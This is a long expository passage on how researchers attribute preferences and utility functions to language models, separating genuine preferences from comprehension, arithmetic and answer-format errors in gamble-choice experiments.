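# Competence versus performance in attributing preferences to language models

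## Preferences, utility functions and the errors that can disguise them

The competence–performance distinction, which comes from linguistics, separates the underlying capacity or state that a test aims to measure (competence) from what a system does on a given occasion, which other factors also affect (performance). It matters for large language models because researchers increasingly ask what these models prefer. When a model chooses one gamble over another, the choice may reflect what the model is disposed to favour, or it may reflect a misread number, an arithmetic error or the layout of the question. Models often make inconsistent choices between gambles, outcomes or tasks, and researchers disagree about what remains once the errors are removed. Some see one set of values with noise added. Others think that models have several preference orderings that vary with context, that the question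 itself creates the answers, or that preferences are only a convenient summary of behaviour.

### The vocabulary of choice

In the thinnest useful sense, a *preference* is a disposition to choose one option over another. A model that picks tea nearly every time someone offers it tea or coffee prefers tea in this sense. In ordinary speech, the word means more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, and recounts how the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to drop the mental part and define preference through choice alone. Economists have largely not followed him. For language models, the thin sense has one clear advantage, because an experiment can test for a preference without first settling whether the model has a mind.

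*Completeness* means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or treats them as equally good. Someone who cannot rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda, but does not consider them equally bad, has incomplete preferences. *Transitivity* means that an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. An agent that violates transitivity can have cyclic preferences, which can cost it money. In the standard example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then B, then A again, and end up with the same stamp and thirty cents less.

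A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option of any two has the higher number. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it could assign 1 to water, 2 to coffee and 3 to tea. The numbers 1, 5 and 400 would work equally well, since only their order matters.

An expected-utility function carries more information than a ranking of outcomes. *Expected utility* is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has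 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, because it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it has 4.

The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. If someone values 45 dollars in hand as much as a coin flip for 100 dollars or nothing, their certainty equivalent for the flip is 45 dollars. A risk-neutral agent would value the flip at its expected value, 50 dollars, and a risk-averse agent would value it at less. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), which compares economic and machine-learning models of such valuations, imposes two limits on the certainty equivalent. It must lie between the gamble's lowest and highest prize, and it must not fall when a prize or the chance of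 the better prize rises. These limits help identify mistakes. If an agent prefers more money to less, no attitude to risk can explain why it would demand 110 dollars in place of that coin flip.

In a *random utility model* each choice compares fixed option values plus random noise. The commonest version gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)/τ)),

where V stands for an option's value and τ for the scale of the noise. With tea at 3, coffee at 2 and τ at 1, the agent picks tea 73 per cent of the time. The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, proved that the rule by which a language model samples its next word has exactly this form. The model's internal scores for the candidate words play the part of the values, and a setting called temperature scales the noise. But the identity holds for any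 scores whatever. It leaves open whether the value behind an option stays put when the wording, the order or the rest of the menu changes.

### Four claims of rising strength

"The model prefers A to B" can carry any of four claims, and much of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

1. The model's choices are not random.
2. One ordering of the options fits the choices.
3. One expected-utility function fits the choices.
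4. An inner state corresponding to that function causes the choices.

Claim 1 is easy to establish. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios, labelled A and B, and scored the split between the labels from 0 (all the probability on one label) to 1 (an even split). Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000. Their behaviour was about as far from random as possible, but because the portfolios were identical, it doesn't show what the models favour in a portfolio.

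A single ordering can fit a set of choices only if they are complete and transitive. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of Columbia University course notes, states a theorem that on a finite set of options, a relation has a utility function if and only if it is a complete preference relation, meaning one that ranks every pair and contains no cycles. Saying that a model has a utility function in this weak sense therefore only repeats claim 2. Even systematic choices may not fit a single ordering. Suppose three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1, while all other comparisons between balls of the same colour are ties. Someone who carefully compares the boxes pair by pair will prefer box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box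 1.

Claim 3 involves gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the classic result in 1944. It applies to an agent whose preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous (no outcome is infinitely better than another) and also satisfy *independence*. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. Such an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

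The theorem does not establish claim 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), its entry on rivals to expected utility, distinguishes psychological realists, who take the utility function to correspond to a real quantity such as strength of desire, from formalists, who take it to be a convenient way of representing preferences. The theorem is compatible with both views. A lookup table filled in with an expected-utility maximiser's answers would pass every test of claim 3 but contain no quantity corresponding to the function. Claim 4 does not require a feeling, since a stored value that drives the choice would be enough.

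### Breaking expected utility is not always a mistake

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known reason not to treat every departure from claim 3 as an error. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million dollars to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. Most people also prefer a certain 1 million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

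No utility function allows both choices. We can always set the utility of receiving nothing at zero. The first choice then requires 0.10 × u(5 million) to exceed 0.11 × u(1 million). The second requires u(1 million) to exceed 0.89 × u(1 million) + 0.10 × u(5 million). Subtracting 0.89 × u(1 million) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u(1 million) exceeding 0.10 × u(5 million), which contradicts the first requirement.

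Yet people who choose this way need not have misread or miscalculated anything, and many stand by both answers. Some philosophers defend them by redescribing the outcomes. If winning nothing after turning down a sure million counts as nothing plus regret, the contradiction disappears. Critics reply that with enough redescription, no choice would violate the theory. Other philosophers change the rule for valuing gambles. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble is worth the utility of its worse outcome plus r(p) times the improvement from the better outcome, where p is the probability of the better outcome and r expresses how much the agent cares about gains that come only with luck. An agent with r(p) below p can make both Allais choices while keeping one complete, transitive ordering, so claim 2 holds for it but claim 3 fails.

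The rule also separates two motives that expected utility does not distinguish. One person prefers a single cup of coffee to a coin flip between none and two because a second cup would do nothing for her. Another would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting one. Whether such attitudes are fully rational is disputed, mainly because they can lead an agent to make plans that it later abandons. But they are still attitudes, so counting them as slips in a test assumes the conclusion that the test is supposed to establish.

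### Comprehension, arithmetic and format

A *performance error* is a choice caused by misreading, miscalculation or answer format rather than by the model's preferences. It is defined by its cause, so the choice alone is seldom enough to identify one.

Comprehension errors occur when an agent misperceives a probability or prize before it starts weighing the options. Humans routinely make such errors, and can perceive a 10 per cent chance as larger than it is and a 90 per cent chance as smaller. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) traces this distortion to noise in how the brain represents probabilities, with the finest resolution near 0 and 1. The same pattern of resolution appeared when people priced lotteries and when 86 people judged what percentage of the dots in a display had a given colour. The distortion is hard to attribute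 to preferences because the dot task involved no stakes and no choice between options.

An agent can also have the right numbers but make an arithmetic error in working out the expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a sure amount. GPT-4o-mini took 83 per cent of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure amount and 54 per cent of those with a lower one. GPT-5-nano took 99.9 per cent and 0.2 per cent. A liking for risk could explain why GPT-4o-mini accepted so many bad gambles, but it does not readily explain why the model turned down 17 per cent of the good ones, so poor calculation is more likely. This explanation assumes that the model was trying to maximise expected value. A model that follows a different decision procedure, such as avoiding any chance of a loss, does not make an arithmetic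 error when it ignores expected value.

Format errors come from how a question collects its answer, and for language models they can be very large. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should act without asking first, put the same 48 questions in five equivalent formats. The share of cases in which a model chose to act changed by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Models can also favour particular answer labels. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" in yes-or-no questions across all the models it covered, and in one set of reasoning tasks Llama 3.1 8B never answered "2". Larger models leaned less. Wording can also affect the answer. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) suggests that asking which item a model would "select first", instead of which it prefers, may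 favour items that come earlier in the alphabet.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's bias towards certain options comes mainly from their labels or their positions. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values that reviews the dispute, the size of the bias is well established but its direction is not, and swapping the options is the only workable remedy for anyone who can see only the model's text. Letting the model reason first is no substitute, since one model in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) gave the same answer after a swap 87.7 per cent of the time when it answered directly, but only 81.6 per cent when it reasoned first.

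A forced one-word answer can also hide the lack of a preference. Buchanan and Foster measure completeness as the probability that a model replies with one of the permitted labels, and most of their models score close to 1. A high score shows only that a model follows the format, because a model with no ranking of two options must still answer A or B, which is then recorded as a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) avoids this by adding two further answers, "equal preference" and "depends / cannot decide".

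In Buchanan and Foster's data, a pull towards one position does little harm when one option is plainly better. All twelve models ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above its rival, once the experimenters had averaged over both orders. The pull decides the outcome when the options are nearly tied, which is a problem for measuring certainty equivalents because a certainty equivalent is, by definition, a tie.

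### A gamble worth eight tokens

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble that paid 20 tokens with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. (Tokens here are play money, not word fragments.) The gamble's expected value was 10 tokens. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 in whole tokens, with 50 trials of each version. On average, GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The last figure counts as risk neutral because a model that chooses the gamble over 9 tokens, but 10 tokens over the gamble, has a switch point of 9.5.

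Now suppose that a model switches at 8. It could be risk averse, with utility x^ρ for x tokens. Then 0.5 × 20^ρ = 8^ρ, so ρ = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, or about 0.76. It could be risk neutral and read 0.5 as 0.4, because 0.4 × 20 = 8. Or it could be risk neutral, read everything correctly, and lean towards whichever option comes first. If the sure amount always comes first and the lean is worth 2 tokens, then 8 tokens match a gamble worth 10. (A model that simply got the product of 0.5 and 20 wrong could end up at 8 too.)

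All three readings fit inside one formula, which Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, use for the probability of taking a gamble with prize G over a sure amount S:

P(gamble) = σ(τ[w(p)·G^ρ − S^ρ] + b).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero, and τ now sets how sharply the model responds to differences in value. The exponent ρ sets the curvature of the utility function, w(p) is the weight the agent gives to probability p, and b is a constant bias. Risk aversion corresponds to ρ = 0.76, misreading to w(0.5) = 0.4, and bias toward the first option to b = −2τ, with the other parameters left neutral in each case. A single switching point is not enough to determine ρ, w(0.5) and b.

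Asking more questions helps to a limited extent. The table lists the switching points that each reading predicts, along with those of an agent that follows Buchak's rule.

| Reading | 20 or nothing, sure amount first | 20 or nothing, gamble first | 20 or 10, sure amount first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse, utility x^0.76 | 8 | 8 | 14.8 |
| Risk neutral, reads 0.5 as 0.4 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Risk neutral, drawn to the first option | 8 | 12 | 13 |
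| Risk-weighted, r(0.5) = 0.4, utility equal to tokens | 8 | 8 | 14 |

Swapping the order of the options would reveal a bias toward the first one as a gap of 4 tokens. Among the four recent models that Mikaelson and colleagues examined most closely, the largest gap was 0.95 tokens, for Claude Opus 5, and the other three showed none. Order alone is therefore unlikely to explain an 8 in those models, though older and smaller models may differ.

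Curved utility is harder to distinguish from misread probabilities. Changing the prize or the probability may not help, because an agent that reads every probability p as p^1.32 gives the same answers as the risk-averse agent for every gamble that pays one prize or nothing. Their answers differ only when the worse outcome also pays something, as in the last column. Tong and colleagues faced the same problem with human subjects and had to assume a form for the utility function before they could extract a probability weight from a certainty equivalent. The two can also be hard to separate in a language model. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to simulate fear, both the fitted utility curve and the fitted probability curve bent.

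The misreader and the risk-weighted agent match in every column, and would match for any gamble with two prizes, because r(p) and a misread probability enter the calculation in the same place. The misreader is mistaken about the number 0.5, whereas the risk-weighted agent's weighting reflects its attitude to risk. Asking the model to state the probability might tell them apart, but observing more choices between such gambles would not. In general, behaviour alone does not determine which preferences and errors produced it.

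## What the competence–performance distinction means for a preference

Noam Chomsky drew the distinction between competence and performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). It helps explain why fluent speakers stumble over their own language. English speakers easily understand "The mouse the cat chased ran", but most get lost in "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran", even though it only repeats the same construction. They know the rule but run out of working memory. By contrast, an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge needed to understand it.

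### From infants to language models

Psychologists took up the distinction because infants and animals often cannot show what they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives two cases with opposite outcomes. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which objects float in the air than at shows in which objects rest on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported things to fall, and may drop toys only because they control their hands poorly. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack competence for language.

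Firestone also discusses image classifiers that confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the classifier can only pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, people agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. A language model that must answer A or B is in a similar position, so if it answers A, that may mean only that B was worse.

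This literature also discusses preferences, but as something that makes abilities harder to measure. A psychologist who wants to compare how rats, children and adults learn from rewards has to offer the rats water, the children stickers and the adults money, because otherwise a difference in taste would look like a difference in learning. An animal may fail to touch a mark it sees on itself in a mirror because it doesn't care about the mark. Preference tests have the opposite problem, because gaps in what a model can do make it harder to find out what it favours.

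The mirror example comes from *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), which describes three kinds of auxiliary factor that can hide a language model's capacity. The first is an extra demand in the task, such as having to report a judgement as "1" or "2". The second is too little computation. The paper cites an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big to fit. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The third is interference inside the network. A small network that has learned a general method for a kind of addition can still get new sums wrong because answers it memorised earlier override the method.

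All three could distort a choice between gambles. The answer format may bias the model towards one label, a one-word reply may leave it no room to multiply probabilities by payoffs, and a habit of picking the first option may override its comparison of the gambles' values.

### Do language models have such a gap?

Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, argues that language models make linguistic errors because their competence is flawed. In 2023, he had argued that people who misread a sentence often recover if they get more time, but that more time doesn't help a language model. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, take him to mean that a network always computes the probability of the next word in the same way from its weights and the preceding text. On that reading, a model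 has no performance limits that could make its behavior differ from its competence.

Hu and Levy replied with an experiment. To test whether a model has learned that "The keys to the cabinet" needs a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is" as the next word, or ask it in words which one should come next. Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, the most advanced of which was a version of GPT-3.5, in tasks that covered word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Reading the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking, and the two measures agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy suggested that if language models have a competence, it lies in the probabilities they assign to strings of words, and that their answers to prompts are performance.

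In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) counted even string probabilities as performance. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small Llama and Qwen models to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. On syntax, it scored 97 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when they asked the models directly. But van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Large Language Models* that such a classifier can pick up information the model never uses. The 97 per cent score therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models rely on it.

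Katzir's argument about time is weaker now than when he made it. Millière and Rathkopf point to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and solve more hard mathematics problems when allowed to write more steps. Katzir could reply that the extra steps change only the text the network works from, not the function it computes. That is true, but people who work out a sum on paper also change what they are looking at, and we still say they can do sums.

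For preferences, it matters little who is right. If a model multiplies 0.5 by 20 and gets 8, its choice between the gamble and 9 tokens is poor evidence of its attitude to risk, even if Katzir is right that it lacks the knowledge and has not merely slipped. Van Duijn and colleagues give a parallel from childhood: a child can fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Her gap in language is real, but the test was not meant to measure it. The same fault can therefore be a competence error in arithmetic and a performance error in a test of preference. It can also occur every time, so regularity does not prove that a choice reflects a preference.

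Hu and Levy's proposal is harder to apply to preferences. A high probability for "Every child has studied" suggests that a model has learned the rule, because most writers follow it. But a high probability for "I would rather have tea" may show only that people often write that sentence. Researchers do infer preferences from the probabilities of answer labels, but those probabilities also reflect any bias the model has towards a label itself.

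### A test with no answer key

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a normative standard under ideal conditions. They call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity under test. Grammar and arithmetic have a normative standard but preference does not, so this definition cannot identify auxiliary demands when preference is being tested. Without right answers, we can say only that a demand changed the choice, not that it lowered performance.

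A model that takes 3 tokens over an even chance of 20 isn't necessarily making a mistake. As with the switch at 8 tokens, it may have misread the probability, it may dislike risk, or its training may have led it to avoid gambling of any kind.

Because preference tests have no correct answers, some standard remedies are also risky. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Examples explain the task in a grammar test, but a few example choices between gambles would show the model which gambles to pick. Asking the model to calculate expected value first has a similar drawback, since it may correct the arithmetic but also suggest that expected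 value should decide the choice.

### Three things an "underlying preference" could be

When researchers say that errors hide a model's real preference, they may mean a stored valuation that causes its choices, the choice it would make if it understood and calculated correctly, or the function that best fits its answers, and these can differ.

The word "error" has its clearest meaning when a model has a stored valuation. The model ranks A above B internally, but something interferes and it answers B. Finding a stored valuation requires looking inside the network. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, the system must be able to use that information, using it must enable behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances,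 and the state must help cause that behaviour. By analogy, a stored valuation would be a state that varies with how strongly the model favours an option. Increasing its value should make the model choose that option more often, however the question is worded.

Yetman limits his account to states that track how things are, as a map does, and leaves out goal-like states. This matters for preferences because a model may well have a state that tracks how much people would pay for a prize. Even if editing that state changed the model's choices, the edit might have worked by changing what the model takes the prize to be worth to others. The model may also have no stored valuation to find, if it works out a fresh comparison for each question. Van Duijn and colleagues add that editing experiments need access to a model's weights, so most researchers can run them only on small models.

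The corrected choice is the one a model would make if it understood and calculated correctly, and it does not require a stored preference. It is closest to Chomsky's idea of competence, since it concerns what a system would do without certain obstacles. An experimenter could try to remove those obstacles in several ways, such as giving the model a calculator, letting it reason at length, or rewriting the gamble in plainer words. The corrected preference is reasonably well defined if these all lead to the same choice, but if they don't, the model may have no single corrected preference. The correction must also be limited to understanding and calculation. If it required obeying expected utility as well, it would treat people as mistaken when they make both of Allais's choices because of an attitude they hold on reflection.

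Defining a preference as the function that best fits a model's choices requires the least of the model. Katzir's lectures give a general criterion for choosing a hypothesis H to explain data D, which is to minimise |H| + |D : H|, the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis. He applies it to grammars, but it also works for choices. Ten options make 45 pairs, so a plain list of a model's choices takes 45 bits. An ordering of the ten options takes about 22 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10!), and each exception adds roughly 5 more, because it has to identify one pair among 45. The ordering is therefore shorter than the list if there are no more than about four exceptions.

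An "error" in this sense is only an exception to the fitted function, whatever its cause. If a misreading affects every answer in the same way, the function will fit the misread answers, and none of them will count as errors. For the model that reads 0.5 as 0.4 and switches at 8 tokens, the best-fitting function can be risk-averse, even though the model would switch at 10, the risk-neutral choice, if it read the probability correctly. A researcher who could examine the model's internals might find that it values each token equally and also that it assigns this gamble a value of 8, so even "stored valuation" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether it refers to prizes or gambles.

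### Questions that do have right answers

Preferences have no correct answers, but several of the abilities needed to choose between gambles can be tested with questions that do. One check is to have the model restate the gamble. If it faces an even chance of winning 20 tokens, the experimenter can ask how often it would expect to win in 40 tries (the correct answer is 20). This is a better question than "What is the probability?", which a model can answer by copying "0.5" from the prompt.

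The question about expected value also has a right answer, 10 tokens. A correct reply shows that the model can multiply when asked, but it doesn't show that the model multiplied while choosing. A wrong reply matters only if the model's decision procedure involves multiplying.

An experimenter can also offer a dominated option, such as an even chance of 15 play-money tokens alongside an even chance of 20. Choosing the 15 is a mistake only if the model wants more tokens. If it has no interest in play money, neither choice is wrong. The experimenter can give the question a right answer by telling the model to collect as many tokens as possible, but the question then tests whether the model can pursue a stated goal.

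If options A and B are the same gamble, neither answer is wrong. A consistent lean towards A can come only from the label, the position or some other feature of the format, as it did with the identical portfolios that Buchanan and Foster offered. The size of the lean indicates how far to distrust the model's choices between nearly tied options. The same reasoning applies when a gamble's probability is written once as "0.5" and once as "one chance in two".

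Someone who makes both of Allais's choices could pass all of these checks, since none of them assumes that a rational agent maximises expected utility. But the checks are themselves prompted questions, so Hu and Levy's warning applies to them. A model might use a probability correctly when it chooses and still fail to restate it. A failed check is good reason to suspect an error, but the evidence is much stronger if correcting the specific fault also changes the choice in the direction expected if that fault were the cause.

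### Why an inconsistency cannot prove its own explanation

Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about whether to blame bad answers on performance. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards and have to say which ones they must turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only five of 128 university students solved one puzzle of this kind, but 22 of 24 people solved it when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp. Stich (1985) gives these figures in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, a reply to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen.

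Cohen had argued in 1981 that no such experiment could show that people reason by irrational principles. On his account, philosophers work out what counts as good reasoning by finding the simplest set of principles that captures most of people's intuitions about particular inferences. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying competence must systematise the same intuitions in the same way. Both therefore arrive at the same principles, so human competence matches the standard of good reasoning. Cohen attributed the many mistakes people still make to performance.

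Stich objected that reasoning competence may differ between people, just as the grammar in a French speaker's head differs from that in a Korean speaker's. If so, Cohen's method yields several standards and no way to choose among them. Stich also saw no reason why a competence should be rational. If a stupid inference follows from someone's own principles, the principles are stupid too. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, tested the appeal to performance errors. If wrong answers came from random lapses of attention or memory, people who did badly on one task should do no worse than others on the next. But scores on many of the tasks were correlated, and Stanovich and West concluded that performance errors explain only a small part of the gap between how people reason and how they should.

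They could run their test because they had committed to a particular kind of error, the passing lapse, which yields a prediction. Cohen's defence, however, is unfalsifiable because it is compatible with any result. He held that if people turned out to have a different competence, their intuitions would be different too, and philosophers would have to revise the standard to match.

The same thing can easily happen with language models. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A researcher who is sure that the model has a consistent ordering can explain the cycle as one performance error. If the error was choosing C over A, the true ordering is A, B, C. If it was A over B, the ordering is B, C, A, and if it was B over C, the ordering is C, A, B. Each option comes top in one of these orderings and bottom in another. The cycle gives no reason to pick one of them, and no reason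 to believe there was an error at all.

Testing more options does not help if the researcher can dismiss any number of choices as performance errors. For any ordering of ten options and its reverse, each of the 45 pairwise choices agrees with one or the other. One of the two orderings must therefore match at least 23 choices, even if the model chose at random. The researcher could then dismiss the rest, at most 22, as errors.

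A choice should count as a performance error only if a separate test shows the error, because the inconsistency it is supposed to explain can't also be the evidence for it. The puppet shows provided such a test for infants by measuring an expectation about falling objects without requiring the infants to use their hands. The study of Nim also provided one, but there the performance explanation failed. Separate tests could also help resolve a dispute about analogies. Millière and Rathkopf describe how models that solved puzzles with strings of letters did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy, while Webb and colleagues attributed the errors to the need to count positions in the new alphabet. Webb's explanation is more credible if models also count badly when no analogy is involved, and if the puzzles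 become easy when a program does the counting.

In the cycle above, the model might restate two of the choices correctly but mix up the prizes for B and C. That would be a reason, independent of the cycle, to doubt its choice of B over C. If it switches to C once the prizes are clear, the ordering C, A, B has real support. The model that switches at 8 tokens might answer that it would win 16 times in 40 tries. That would support the claim that it misread the question, which also predicts a switch at 10 once it has the right figure. If it answers 20 times, calculates 10 tokens and still switches at 8 whichever option comes first, calling the 8 an error would need other evidence.

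A model can pass these checks and still make inconsistent choices. Stich's point that human reasoning competence may itself be faulty also applies here. If a model understands every option but still chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, its preferences may be circular.

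## The view that there is one utility function, plus noise

If a model understands every option and still prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its choices count against the view that models have a single utility function. Defenders of this view reply that such cycles are rare in capable models, and that one fixed ordering with some random variation accounts for nearly all the choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the view.

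### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They sampled each answer independently, so a model had no access to its earlier choices and could not use them to stay consistent.

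Mazeika and colleagues used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. They started with a random selection, then added pairs that looked close in utility and had few earlier comparisons. In the conference version, published later in 2025, they asked the model about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, a random utility model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and treats each choice as a fresh draw from two bell curves. The probability of choosing x over y is

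P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If a horse averages 0.5, a kayak averages 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model picks the horse 76 per cent of the time. With a spread of 1.5 for the horse, the figure falls to 62 per cent, because the horse's utility now drops below the kayak's more often.

A computer adjusts the 500 averages and 500 spreads until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones. With so many adjustable numbers, a good fit alone would prove little, so the fitted utilities are tested on pairs that the fit did not use. They correctly predicted the favoured outcome in 92.0 per cent of those pairs for GPT-4o, and in 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random.

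Cycles were also rare. If a model chose at random among three outcomes, its three choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the rate fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. (GPT-4o's rate was about 2.5 per cent, if the logarithm that Mazeika and colleagues report for it is to base 10.)

The models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, also fitted a utility function better, with a correlation of 0.76. We would expect this trend if each model has one utility function and most of the inconsistency comes from misreading and confusion, since better models misread less. The trend is harder to explain if models merely repeat scattered opinions from their training data, because nothing would then make thousands of separate answers fit one scale.

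Superficial changes to the question also had little effect on the fitted utilities. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, these correlated strongly across seven languages, several sets of option labels, and prompts with typing errors or long software logs. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that other deployment contexts shift preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the Thurstonian fit for 28 combinations of model and subject area. All the fits exceeded 85 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs, though the paper's main result is a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour.

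Larger models also had more similar utilities to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Critics could take this to mean that the models have learned what people usually say about kayaks and asteroids. Mazeika and colleagues answer that a utility function has far more structure than a simple bias, wherever it came from. They are right in the thin sense of preference, since a disposition to choose can have any origin. *AI Wellbeing* (2026), from the same Center for AI Safety group, extends the argument beyond choice. It reports that several measures of what is good or bad for a model agree more closely in larger models, but it does not conclude that the models are conscious.

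### Lotteries

A single ordering supports only claim 2, that one ranking fits the choices. To test claim 3, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility calculated from its prizes. If nothing has utility 0 and 100 dollars has utility 1, the lottery's utility should be 0.5. The average error was smaller for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between error and MMLU score.

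The trend was weaker (−0.68) for events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility over the possible candidates, weighted by how likely each was. Because the prompt doesn't state these probabilities, a model cannot reach that result by multiplying numbers in the prompt.

The match is more impressive than it may look, because the two utility scales need not agree. The scale for sure outcomes is fitted to how often a model's choices vary, whereas expected-utility theory derives its scale from choices between gambles. Even a perfect expected-utility maximiser could fail this test if the utility that governs its gambles were a nonlinear function of the one that governs how often its choices vary.

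Part of the fall in average error could come from larger models reading lotteries correctly, whatever rule they then use to value them. Anyone who wants more money will value an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing somewhere between the two prizes, which limits the error to half the distance between them. A small model that misreads the lottery may put its value outside that range. An average over many lotteries is also weak evidence about the specific pattern that Allais described.

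For claim 4, which requires an inner state that causes the choices, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict the average and spread of each outcome's utility. The classifiers did little better than chance in Llama 3.2 1B, but in larger models their accuracy approached that of the fitted utilities. This meets the first of Yetman's conditions, that the state carry the information, but doesn't show whether the models use that information to choose.

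### How fine is the scale?

High accuracy and rare cycles are compatible with a very coarse utility function. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five equal groups, from catastrophes at the bottom to great benefits for humanity at the top. It always chooses the outcome from the better group, and picks either with equal probability when both are from the same group.

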